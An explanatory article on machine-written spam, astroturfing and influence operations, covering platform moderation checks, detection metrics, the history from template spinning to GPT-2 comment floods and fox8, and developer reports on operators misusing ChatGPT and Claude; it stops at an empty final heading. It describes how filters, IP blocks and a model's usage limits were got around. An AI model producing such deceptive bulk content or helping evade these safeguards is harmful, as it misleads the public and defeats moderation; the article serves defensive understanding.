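# Machine-generated persuasive text and AI content moderation

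## What counts as deceptive machine-written text, and how do platforms filter what people post?

Machine-generated persuasive text is writing that a large language model (LLM) produces to influence what people believe, buy or vote for. An LLM is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and writes new text in response to instructions. Most of its output is harmless, including most persuasive text, such as advertising copy, cover letters and appeals for donations. Problems arise when one operator uses an LLM to pose as many people, or to post more messages on a site than anyone can read.

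Platforms try to keep out deceptive machine-written text through content moderation, the rules, software and staff they use to decide which posts to leave up, show to fewer readers or remove. Much of this system was built when a person needed minutes to write a message but could copy it instantly. Language models can now write a new message in little more time than it takes to copy one.

### Spam, astroturfing and influence operations

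Spam is unwanted text that someone sends or posts in bulk, usually for money or attention. An older definition, in *SPAM* (2011), covers any message sent to many recipients who did not ask for it, whatever it contains, as well as the same message posted repeatedly where it is off topic. *The History of Digital Spam* (2019) drops the volume requirement, because a carefully targeted phishing email, such as one that tricks its reader into handing over a password, can be spam too. It instead defines spam by the attempt to steer people, or a system such as a search ranking, for the spammer's advantage. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the social network Bluesky's simpler definition: "Unwanted, repeated, or unrelated actions that bother users."

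Astroturfing, a pun on artificial grass and "grassroots", means making a campaign run by one sponsor look like the independent opinion of many people. It hides the "who" and the "why" of a message, as *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) puts it. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) describes a small early case in which nine fake Twitter accounts sent a single political link to chosen users. Many of those users passed it on within hours, and Google's real-time search picked it up. Ordinary spammers want clicks, but these operators wanted the link to look popular, so the paper's detection system focuses on how a message spreads rather than on its wording.

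Some campaigns fall between astroturfing and grassroots movements. Jakesch et al. (2021), in *Trend Alert*, studied campaigns in an Indian general election in which a political organisation gathered supporters and asked them to join a planned push on Twitter. The support was real, but the organisation directed it centrally.

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Some of these operations use astroturfing. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a two-tier Iranian network in which invented "creators", such as fake political scientists, posted content and "amplifier" accounts spread it. A Russian network aimed AI-generated content at Sub-Saharan Africa and presented it as grassroots news.

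Bulk deceptive content, the widest of these terms, covers many texts that serve one purpose and mislead readers about who wrote them, how many people agree, or what is true. For example, if one lobbyist sends a council a thousand accurate complaints about a bus timetable under a thousand different names, the complaints still mislead the council about how many people are complaining. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the authenticity of the people speaking from the accuracy of their claims.

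### Did a machine write it, and does it deceive?

People often run these two questions together, and the answers are independent. Restaurant reviews supply an example of every combination.

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | A diner describes last night's meal | A paid worker praises a restaurant he has never visited |
| **A language model wrote or rewrote it** | A non-native speaker has a chatbot tidy the English in her review of a meal she ate | One operator orders 200 reviews from a model and posts them as 200 diners |

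People were paid to post fake reviews before AI could write them. *Serf and Turf* (2011) describes this trade, known as "crowdturfing". A customer brings a campaign to an agent, who splits it into small tasks and pays workers to do them. The workers send back screenshots or links to prove that they posted the reviews. Even a perfect text detector, which is software that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage, would pass these reviews because people wrote them, but it would flag an honest review from a diner who used AI to help with her English.

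American law focuses on deception. The Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews took effect in October 2024, and FTC staff say it targets fake, false or otherwise deceptive reviews. The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that the rule has no requirements specific to AI but still applies to AI-generated reviews. The review site Yelp, by contrast, requires reviews to come from first-hand experience and doesn't let reviewers write them with outside AI tools. The non-native speaker in the table therefore breaks Yelp's rules, even though her review doesn't mislead anyone about her meal.

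### What platform rules forbid

In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the public rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 and found that 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content. Twenty-five extend existing rules to cover it, so spam, scams and impersonation are forbidden whether or not they are made with AI. Eighteen address disclosure or labelling. Only five restrict AI content that breaks no other rule, and two of those, Yelp and the programming forum Stack Overflow, ban users from posting AI-written text anywhere on the site. Stack Overflow does so partly on the grounds that anyone who wants a chatbot's answer can ask a chatbot directly.

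The count overstates how far the labelling rules cover text. When platforms require disclosure because realistic media might fool viewers, they usually mean images, audio and video, and TikTok's definition of AI-generated content lists only those. Medium, a writing platform, is an exception. It requires disclosure of AI text, keeps fully AI-generated articles out of its recommendations and does not let authors put AI writing behind its paywall. Gao and colleagues caution that these are stated policies and that practice may differ. They also observe that Medium and Yelp rely more on limiting how many people see AI content than on finding and removing all of it, which they attribute to unreliable detection, particularly for text.

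Platforms' older spam policies cover the scale of posting. Reddit forbids "repeated or unsolicited mass engagement", according to Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem*. In 2025 Facebook demoted comments and cut the reach of posts from about 500,000 accounts for spam and inauthentic behaviour, according to The Nightly's *Meta removes 10 million Facebook profiles in effort to combat spam*. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new measures against bots in March 2026 but declined to set a sitewide rule on AI-written text. PPC Land (2026) reports that the company cares whether a human is behind the account and leaves individual communities to judge the text.

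### One post through the pipeline

Suppose a new member of a discussion site posts a comment recommending a restaurant. Platforms run different checks in different orders and keep many of the details private, so the sequence of checks described here is a composite.

At sign-up, the site asks for a working email address or phone number, and may also set a puzzle that is hard for scripts to solve. This is meant to stop a Sybil attack, in which one actor runs many false identities to gain the influence of many people. Most of the fake accounts LinkedIn catches are caught at this stage. Fraud Blocker, which sells anti-fraud software, reproduces LinkedIn's own counts for the first half of 2025: 61.2 million stopped at registration, 22.2 million restricted later on the company's initiative, and 385,900 removed after somebody reported them. The check makes accounts more expensive to create, but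 doesn't examine what they post. It relies on operators losing each account after a limited number of messages.

**Rate limits** cap how many comments an account may post in a minute or a day. Unusual speed can also trigger a closer look. Under Reddit's 2026 policy, it is one of the signals that can lead the company to ask for proof that a human is behind an account, for example with a passkey (Shopifreaks, *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts*, 2026). A passkey requires a physical action from a person, though PPC Land notes that it cannot show whether the same person is behind fifty other accounts. This approach is based on the assumption that writing takes a person time, so an account that posts faster than anyone can type must be automated. A cap also works best when each spam message earns so little that posting slowly would be unprofitable.

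**Duplicate matching** reduces a comment to a short numerical fingerprint and searches recent posts for the same fingerprint or a very similar one. If 400 accounts have recommended the same restaurant in the same words, the software can detect the repetition. More than the other checks, this one relies on the assumption that fresh wording takes effort, so anyone who wants 10,000 messages will reuse text.

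A trained program called a **classifier** then scores the comment for signs of spam or abuse. According to *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), platforms traditionally build one by writing rules, having people label example posts according to those rules, and training a model on the labelled examples. (The newer approach in the paper's title gives the written rules directly to a language model.) The site picks a threshold and acts on posts that score above it. In a common variant, which *Lost in Moderation* (2025) calls a hybrid or cascade, only posts close to the threshold go to a person. Classifiers rely on new spam resembling old spam, which is a reasonable assumption as long as spammers lack the time or money to keep rewriting posts until one gets through.

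The site also considers an account's reputation. It may hold back a comment from a week-old account with no history, while publishing one from a member with years of well-received posts without delay. This assumes that a good posting history takes a long time to create. One Reddit moderator proposed making accounts wait a year before they could hide their posting history, and PPC Land quotes the reasoning: "Increase the $ cost of bot farming to reduce bot farms."

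**Human review.** If the comment still looks doubtful, or a reader reports it, it joins a queue. At Reddit, that queue may go to the company's safety staff or to the volunteers who run each community, an arrangement that Reddit (2024) describes as "layered". *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) calculates the share of posts that people can check by dividing the number that the available moderators can read by the total volume, with software ranking the posts so that the worst come first. For example, 100 moderators who each read 100 posts an hour for eight hours cover 80,000 posts a day, or 1% of the posts on a site that receives 8 million. If the volume doubles and the number of moderators stays the same, the share falls to 0.5%. Human review therefore depends on writing taking enough effort that moderators can keep up with the number of suspicious posts.

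Manual moderation is also slow. Singh and colleagues used Bluesky's public moderation logs for 2025 to measure the delay between a post and its label. The median delay was 1.7 seconds for spam, which suggests that those labels are automated. It was 8.4 days for "rude" and 13 days for "intolerant", labels that Bluesky confirms its moderators apply by hand.

**Appeal.** If the site removes the comment, its author can appeal. Discourse, which makes forum software, promises on its own forum to review appeals within seven days and, if an appeal succeeds, to restore the post and lift any penalty. Appeals processes rely on plausible complaints taking some effort to write, so that those who appeal are disproportionately people with a case. Users often can't appeal AI labels. Gao and colleagues found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users contest an automatic label marking their work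 as machine-made.

### Counting the mistakes

A false negative is a rule-breaking post that the filter lets through. The false positive rate is the share of innocent posts that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the filter catches.

A filter with a low false positive rate can still have low precision, because innocent posts far outnumber bad ones. If 10,000 of a million posts are spam, a filter that catches 90% of the spam and has a false positive rate of 1% will flag 9,000 spam posts and 9,900 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are spam, is about 48%.

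The companies' own figures also use different denominators. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision for the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a much lower error rate because it counts mistakes against everything people posted that quarter. Of those hundreds of billions of items, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1%. Since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million, that could still mean a very large number of wrongful removals.

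Neither number measures what the filters missed, nor does the "proactive" rate that companies publish. Meta told the UK Parliament that it acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.9% of them before any user complained. That percentage leaves out any fake accounts Meta didn't act on. A platform that caught only one fake account in ten would still have a proactive rate of 100% if it found those accounts before any user complained.

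To estimate recall, someone has to read a random sample of all posts. Singh and colleagues could do this for Bluesky because its posts and moderation labels are public. Their annotators judged 27 of 1,000 random posts harmful, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of those, a recall of 0.222. With only 27 harmful posts in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. Precision was 0.837 in a separate sample of 1,000 labelled posts, which excluded the spam label. Of 36 harmful image posts that the automated system had missed, 22 had scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more such posts but also flag more innocent ones. Xiong and colleagues write that false negatives let harm scale, while false positives erode users' trust.

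## How did mass-produced text develop from word-swapping templates to language models?

Duplicate matching works only while spammers reuse their text, and they found ways around it long before language models existed. One of the simplest is template spinning, which produces many versions of one text by swapping words or phrases at marked places. A common notation puts each set of options in curly braces:

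```
I {love|like|enjoy|adore} the {bread|rolls|cakes|pies} at this {bakery|shop|place|store}.
```

The software picks one option from each set. Three slots with four options each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different sentences. A review with ten such slots has 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible versions, from a list of only 40 words.

All of these versions have the same fixed words in the same order, which in the short example are "I … the … at this …". The options also recur. Two versions picked at random from the ten-slot template will match in two or three slots on average, and only about 6% of pairs will differ in all ten. A reader who sees only one of these reviews has little reason to suspect anything, but could work out the template by comparing fifty of them.

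### Spinning articles for search engines

Spinning became a business because search engines treat links to a site as a sign of its value. Spammers posted articles across the web with links to whatever they were promoting. Google responded with its Panda and Penguin updates, which penalised duplicated or manipulated pages, so spammers needed articles that looked original.

For *DSpin* (2014), Zhang, Wang and Voelker bought and reverse-engineered The Best Spinner, reputedly the most popular tool for spinning articles. It cost $77 a year and came with a dictionary of 750,114 synonyms. Its manual advised changing at least one word in four, because popular plagiarism checkers compared runs of four or more words. Some of the output read awkwardly, but that hardly mattered because it was meant for search engines. People who didn't want to run the software could pay $5 to have 500 articles spun and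 posted for them.

The researchers used the tool's dictionary to detect its output. The software can't swap a word that isn't in the dictionary, so that word stays in every version. These words made up only about 6% of a typical article, but they were enough to identify it. Spun versions of the same article shared 75% to 98% of them, depending on the settings, compared with 28% for unrelated articles. The researchers then ran the method on 427,881 English pages from wikis overrun by spammers, and it identified 52% as spun. When they manually checked 198 groups of matching pages, they found no unrelated articles grouped together. However, the method requires a copy of the dictionary, which wouldn't be available if a spammer used a private template.

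Email filters also began to use patterns. *Spamming Botnet* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that derived search patterns from spam sent by networks of hijacked computers. It found 7,721 separate campaigns in three months of sampled Hotmail messages.

### Stitching sentences and predicting words

Other spammers did without an original article. In 2002, Microsoft researchers found more than a million web addresses, all run from a single machine, whose pages consisted of grammatical German sentences in random order. The text changed every time they downloaded a page, and Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2005) acknowledge in *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* that they would otherwise have missed the site.

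Their filter sampled 84 five-word phrases from each page and counted how many also appeared on at least four other pages. For most of the German pages, the count was between 50 and 80. But the method also flagged weather sites and shopping catalogues, which reuse stock phrases for legitimate reasons, so someone still had to check the results.

A Markov generator builds text one word at a time instead of copying whole sentences. It chooses each word based on what followed the previous few words in a collection of real writing. The phrases sound natural, but the text soon drifts off topic. *Detecting Fake Content with Relative Entropy Scoring* (Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon, 2008) first tried a standard test that measures how improbable a text is under a statistical model of normal English. On a scale where 1 is best, the test scored 0.88 against the generator that used the fewest previous words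 and 0.25 against one that used slightly more.

They then looked for places where an earlier word should have determined a later one. After "ladies and", for example, a person almost always writes "gentlemen", but a generator whose memory holds only "and" could write anything. This raised the score from 0.25 to 0.88, although the new test scored only 0.58 against the generator with the longest memory. Each increase in memory made the text harder to detect, and modern language models use far more of the preceding text than any of these generators did.

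Computer-generated nonsense could be published even where experts were supposed to read it first. SCIgen, a program that assembles random computer science papers from a fixed set of grammatical rules, produced papers for real conferences. Labbé, Labbé and Portet report that the publishers IEEE and Springer withdrew more than 120 such papers.

### The 2017 net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the data scientist Jeff Kao tried to work out how many were in people's own words (HackerNoon, 2017).

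Kao first removed exact duplicates, which left 2,955,182 distinct texts. Many of these differed by only a few characters or a signature, so he grouped the texts by meaning. Software represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that people use in similar ways. Kao averaged these numbers across each comment and put comments with similar averages in the same cluster. He found nearly 150 clusters. Fewer than 800,000 comments, or 3–4% of the total, were neither duplicates nor part of a cluster.

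The other clusters contained a lot of repeated language, whereas almost every comment in the largest cluster in favour of repeal was unique. Yet these comments all made the same argument in the same slightly stilted tone. When Kao lined them up, he could see the points where the wording changed, and he wrote a search pattern that matched 1.3 million comments. Someone had used a mail merge, the kind of software that fills in names on form letters, to insert a synonym at each point. One of the stock phrases was "People like me".

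In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Max Weiss later used one sentence from this campaign to show how many versions a template can produce. Its eight slots, with three options each, give 3^8 = 6,561 versions, and a comment with two such sentences could take about 43 million forms.

Repetition doesn't prove fraud, because campaign groups often write a letter for their supporters to send. Many of the duplicates on both sides could have come from real people who sent such letters. Kao's method could show that a program had disguised the wording of 1.3 million comments, but nobody could tell from the text whether the people named on the comments had agreed to them.

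New York Attorney General Letitia James investigated that question and reported in May 2021. Arbel (2021) summarizes her main findings in *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press story. Nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. An industry group called Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents per comment. Internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal.

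The group hired six lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), these companies were supposed to recruit supporters with rewards such as gift cards, but made up the responses and attached real people's names. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* describes a comment filed under the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. One advertising firm claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, the firm had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a data breach and most of the rest from its own work on an earlier FCC proceeding.

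The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and did not find that they had broken New York law. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million.

There was also fraud on the other side. A 19-year-old college student in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in support of net neutrality under fake names. Investigators couldn't identify the source of about 1.6 million more. Kao had noticed suspicious campaigns on both sides, but his analysis didn't reveal that one person had submitted a third of all the comments. The FCC voted to repeal the rules in December 2017.

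Schneier on Security (2021) argued that the attack came to light because it was relatively crude, and that AI would make it possible to generate convincing comments on the same scale. Crudeness does explain how Kao caught the 1.3 million mail-merged comments, which he identified by their structure. It explains less about the stolen names, since better writing wouldn't have hidden that names came from a data breach or that one belonged to a dead man.

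### A language model writes to Medicaid

Before the Attorney General reported, a Harvard undergraduate named Weiss had tried mass-producing public comments with AI. Weiss had seen how much advocacy groups valued public comment periods and, according to the Harvard Gazette (2020), wanted federal agencies to understand how easily someone could flood a comment period.

Weiss targeted a consultation on Idaho's request to add work requirements to Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. He downloaded 18,896 comments from 21 earlier consultations on similar plans in other states, removed repeated form-letter text and replaced the names of other states, cities and governors with Idaho's. He then trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, further on these comments, using the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers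 adjusted during training).

The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant. Some made legal or financial arguments, and others described invented personal experiences, such as 35 years as a social worker in Idaho.

From 26 to 30 October 2019, a program on an old laptop pasted these comments into the consultation website, waiting a random time between submissions. After 897 comments, the site stopped accepting connections from the laptop's internet address. The program then sent the other 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt, and the site accepted them. The program submitted 1,001 of the consultation's 1,810 comments, or 55.3%. On the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

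He also tested whether people could identify GPT-2's comments. He recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 108 who could tell apart some deliberately obvious examples. Each judged 20 comments, and on average they got 49.63% right, about the same as chance. They guessed "human" most of the time, so they recognised 67% of the human comments but only 31% of GPT-2's. Several real comments looked suspicious because their writers had left in the words "[Insert Comment Here]", probably from a form letter.

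This test was easier for the model than a real campaign would have been. Weiss had thrown out about half of the comments he read, all the test comments were shorter than 500 characters, and participants spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each. An agency official with more time and knowledge of Medicaid might have done better. But one person can easily read 2,082 short comments, and Weiss put the cost of the whole operation, apart from the survey, at less than $100. Kao's search pattern had worked because 1.3 million comments shared a template, but GPT-2 wrote each comment from scratch, so there was no template to find.

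### The fox8 network

Weiss's experiment showed what a language model could do for an astroturfer. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) described a botnet already using one on Twitter, which they found because its operators made a mistake.

When ChatGPT declined a request in early 2023, it often began with a stock phrase such as "As an AI language model". An operator who posted its answers automatically would also post its refusals. Yang and Menczer searched for that phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, about three-quarters seemed to be people sharing or discussing ChatGPT's output, but some of the others kept linking to the same three websites. One was fox8.news, which had no connection with the real news site fox8.com. The researchers collected every account in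 their search results that had linked to any of the three sites, and named these 1,140 accounts the fox8 botnet.

These accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They used stolen selfies, and their mix of original tweets, replies and retweets made each one look fairly normal. The connections between them looked less normal. The average account followed about 13 others in the network, and any two were roughly 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group that had also posted the ChatGPT phrase.

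The accounts' recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed the use of a language model. About 81% of these were refusals to write something harmful or abusive, and 12% were replies explaining that the model couldn't do what the operator wanted, such as browse Twitter. Abusive requests were more likely to trigger the refusals that made tweets recognisable, so the 81% figure doesn't mean that most of the network's output was abusive.

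Yang and Menczer then checked whether existing tools would have found the accounts without the slip. Botometer, which scores Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, rated nearly all of them as human. So did GPTZero, a commercial text detector, even on the leaked refusals. OpenAI's detector looked more promising. When the researchers averaged its scores over each account's tweets, it achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84 out of 1 on the 1,140 bots and an equal number of human accounts.

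That result didn't hold for ordinary Twitter users. The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, or 41%. The researchers examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had high scores because of one or two very short tweets, since the detector scored even innocent phrases like "thank you" and "amen" highly.

The case shows that operators were using language models for this purpose within months of ChatGPT's release, but not how many. The search could find only operators careless enough to post refusals. Yang and Menczer point out that a simple keyword filter would have removed those tweets, and a model without safeguards wouldn't have written them. They also couldn't confirm that ChatGPT wrote everything the accounts posted.

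### What defenders lost at each step

| Method | Checks it defeated | Clues it left |
|---|---|---|
| Template spinning | Matching whole texts or runs of words | A shared skeleton and words that the software couldn't swap |
| Stitched sentences | Checking grammar or comparing whole pages | Phrases copied from other pages |
| Markov text | Searching for copied passages | Words that didn't fit what came shortly before |
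| GPT-2 in Idaho | Looking for a template, or quickly reading each comment | Hundreds of submissions from one internet address |
| ChatGPT on fox8 | Judging each account separately | Leaked refusals, shared links and accounts that followed one another |

Older checks are still worth running because many spammers don't use newer methods. On the wikis that Zhang and colleagues studied, about 32% of the English pages were exact copies of other pages, even though software to disguise them cost only $77 a year. In the net neutrality consultation, many of the comments favouring repeal arrived in large blocks of identical text.

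## How are language models used in spam and astroturfing today?

Yang and Menczer found the fox8 botnet only because its operators accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals. The companies that run the models don't depend on such mistakes, because they can see what their customers ask for. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish reports on the operators they ban. These reports give the most detailed picture of how astroturfers used language models in 2026.

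### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. (Nimmo later joined OpenAI.) The scale has six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms but real users hardly pick it up, or it spreads between communities on a single platform.
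3. It appears on several platforms and reaches real audiences there.
4. It gets beyond social media, for example into established news outlets.
5. Prominent people, such as politicians, repeat it or respond to it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or carries a call for violence.

The rating records the furthest point a campaign reaches. It doesn't count readers or measure whether anyone changed their mind, so one politician's reaction can put an otherwise obscure campaign in Category Five.

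### Influence sold as a service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations. Anthropic traced one of them, labelled GTG-54002, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Over about ten weeks in mid-2025, the operators registered addresses for roughly 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. They paired the sites with accounts on X and credited the articles to journalists who didn't exist. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the stories and spread them.

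Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and produced the others by rewriting journalists' stories with a political slant for readers in a particular country. It sometimes gave the same story opposite slants for different audiences, or added a political angle to a story that had none. It returned every article in the same format so that the operators' software could publish it automatically. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of roughly 127 per site.

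Because the network supported different sides in different places, Anthropic concluded that its politics depended on who was paying. Anthropic couldn't identify the customers, but it found signs that at least one had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, since the sites ran 318 stories about Congo that mostly supported the Congolese government. Those stories were less than 4% of the total, so most of the output must have had some other purpose.

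Anthropic put the operation in Category Two because most of the articles drew little visible response and nothing spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. It says it intervened before the network could build an audience. The operators also meant the articles to raise the sites' standing with search engines, and likes and comments would be a poor measure of that.

Customers could buy fake public support before language models existed, as the net neutrality comments showed. With a model, an advertising agency can also sell original political writing in 20 languages without hiring anyone who speaks them. Investigators who identify the agency may still not learn who hired it. Anthropic found that a technology company in Istanbul ran a similar business, selling an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia.

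### One person and a program

One person working without an agency ran the operation that Anthropic calls GTG-54006 from Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh. The person wrote a program that asked Claude for invented news in Bengali. Each request produced 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 accompanying image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, equivalent to 100 requests.

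The stories supported the Awami League, the party that lost power in Bangladesh's 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. Other software turned the text into audio and video and scheduled them on YouTube weeks ahead. The operator also planned Facebook and TikTok livestreams for the party's rural supporters who had trouble reading. In an internal message, the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for any of this.

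Weiss had picked the best of his machine-written comments by hand, but the Bangladeshi system ran with very little human checking. Its operator still had to keep changing accounts, using 29 to get around Claude's usage limits and avoid detection.

Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms. But it found no evidence that the videos reached a wider audience, and it couldn't identify all the channels involved. OpenAI uses Category Three for campaigns with some sign of reaching authentic audiences. It rated a 2025 mass-commenting campaign Category Two because the campaign was active on several platforms but showed little evidence of real uptake. By that standard, the Bangladeshi operation would also be Category Two, so the two companies' ratings aren't strictly comparable.

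### Comments from invented Americans

Some operators still want short comments rather than whole articles. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts that probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial governments. OpenAI named their campaign "Data Center Bandwagon".

The operators asked ChatGPT in Chinese for English comments that would appear to come from Americans of various backgrounds. The comments blamed data centres and AI for rising household electricity bills. Accounts on X posted them with links to real news stories about electricity prices. Many Americans sincerely hold the same view, and OpenAI calls the debate legitimate. The deception was about who was speaking and how many people agreed, so checking the facts in each comment would not have exposed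 it.

The same team also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and office clerks. In those roles, they tried to encourage a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube channel to criticise American policy. Much of their other work with ChatGPT was clerical, such as editing reports, tidying lists of usernames and writing code for managing accounts on several platforms.

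OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, but didn't give it a Breakout category. The report's Category One rating applies to a second Chinese campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", whose comments criticised American trade policy. OpenAI has an obvious interest in public opinion of data centres, which may have influenced its decision to publicise a campaign with so little reach.

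### Borrowing the authority of a think tank

In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts for five social platforms, mostly in English, and told it to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. They also generated replies to real people on the newsletter site Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute.

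The institute's website was more elaborate than its promotion, and OpenAI's models didn't write its content. The site listed well-known scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One study of migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

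Fortune (2026) checked the site independently. One listed author didn't know the institute was using her name until the magazine contacted her, and other supposed experts had died before it was founded. The institute rejected the suggestion that it wasn't a legitimate think tank. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but couldn't establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

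Most of the social media posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. The operation used the language model only to advertise the deception. Its apparent expertise came from copied scholarship, which a text detector would classify as human-written because humans wrote it.

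### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two campaigns that got much further. The first, "Dark Clark", was a Russian operation in Latin America that aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. It was named after "Mia Clark", a false identity that the operators apparently used to run a research centre. The centre recruited researchers in Latin America and published more than 60 articles, many of them original research, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). The researchers evidently didn't know they were working for Russians.

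In their most successful hoax, the operators say they emailed schools in May 2026, posing as the education authority for Lima, Peru, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whom some Ukrainians admire, but whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian news outlet reported one such event at a school. A Polish outlet then covered it, and in response a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country.

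That reaction is why OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the highest rating it has given to any operation it has disrupted. The rating is weak evidence of the power of machine-written propaganda, because the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create campaign material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes exceptions such as fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

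The progress reports gave OpenAI an unusually full account of the campaign, but they were unreliable because the operators sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore looked for outside evidence, such as the articles in the Peruvian and Polish press.

The second campaign, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran and used ChatGPT more directly. Its operators invented seven journalists and used the model to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names at roughly a dozen outlets, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

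The operators also used ChatGPT to mass-produce social media comments in English and Persian. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), the comments accused the United States of aggression, questioned whether Israel was a reliable ally and presented Iran as a victim standing up to pressure. Few people liked, viewed or answered them.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaign's articles Category Four and its comments only Category Two. The same operators used the same model for both, but the articles had the advantage of appearing in publications that already had readers. OpenAI sees a similar pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, in which campaigns that got into real news outlets tended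 to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

In Anthropic's report, too, the operations with the largest real audiences distributed their work through state media. One Russian operator used Claude to produce daily material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, and Anthropic rated that operation Category Four.

| Operation | What the model mainly did | Breakout rating |
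|---|---|---|
| GTG-54002, French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote news articles | Two |
| GTG-54006, one person in Bangladesh | Invented headlines and stories | Three, though Anthropic found no wider audience |
| Data Center Bandwagon, China | Wrote comments, edited images and did clerical work | None given |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Wrote posts advertising a website | Three, lower end |
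| Dark Clark, Russia | Wrote internal reports | Five |
| Bogus Bylines, Iran: articles | Polished articles and pitches to editors | Four |
| Bogus Bylines, Iran: comments | Wrote comments in bulk | Two |

### What the developers can't see

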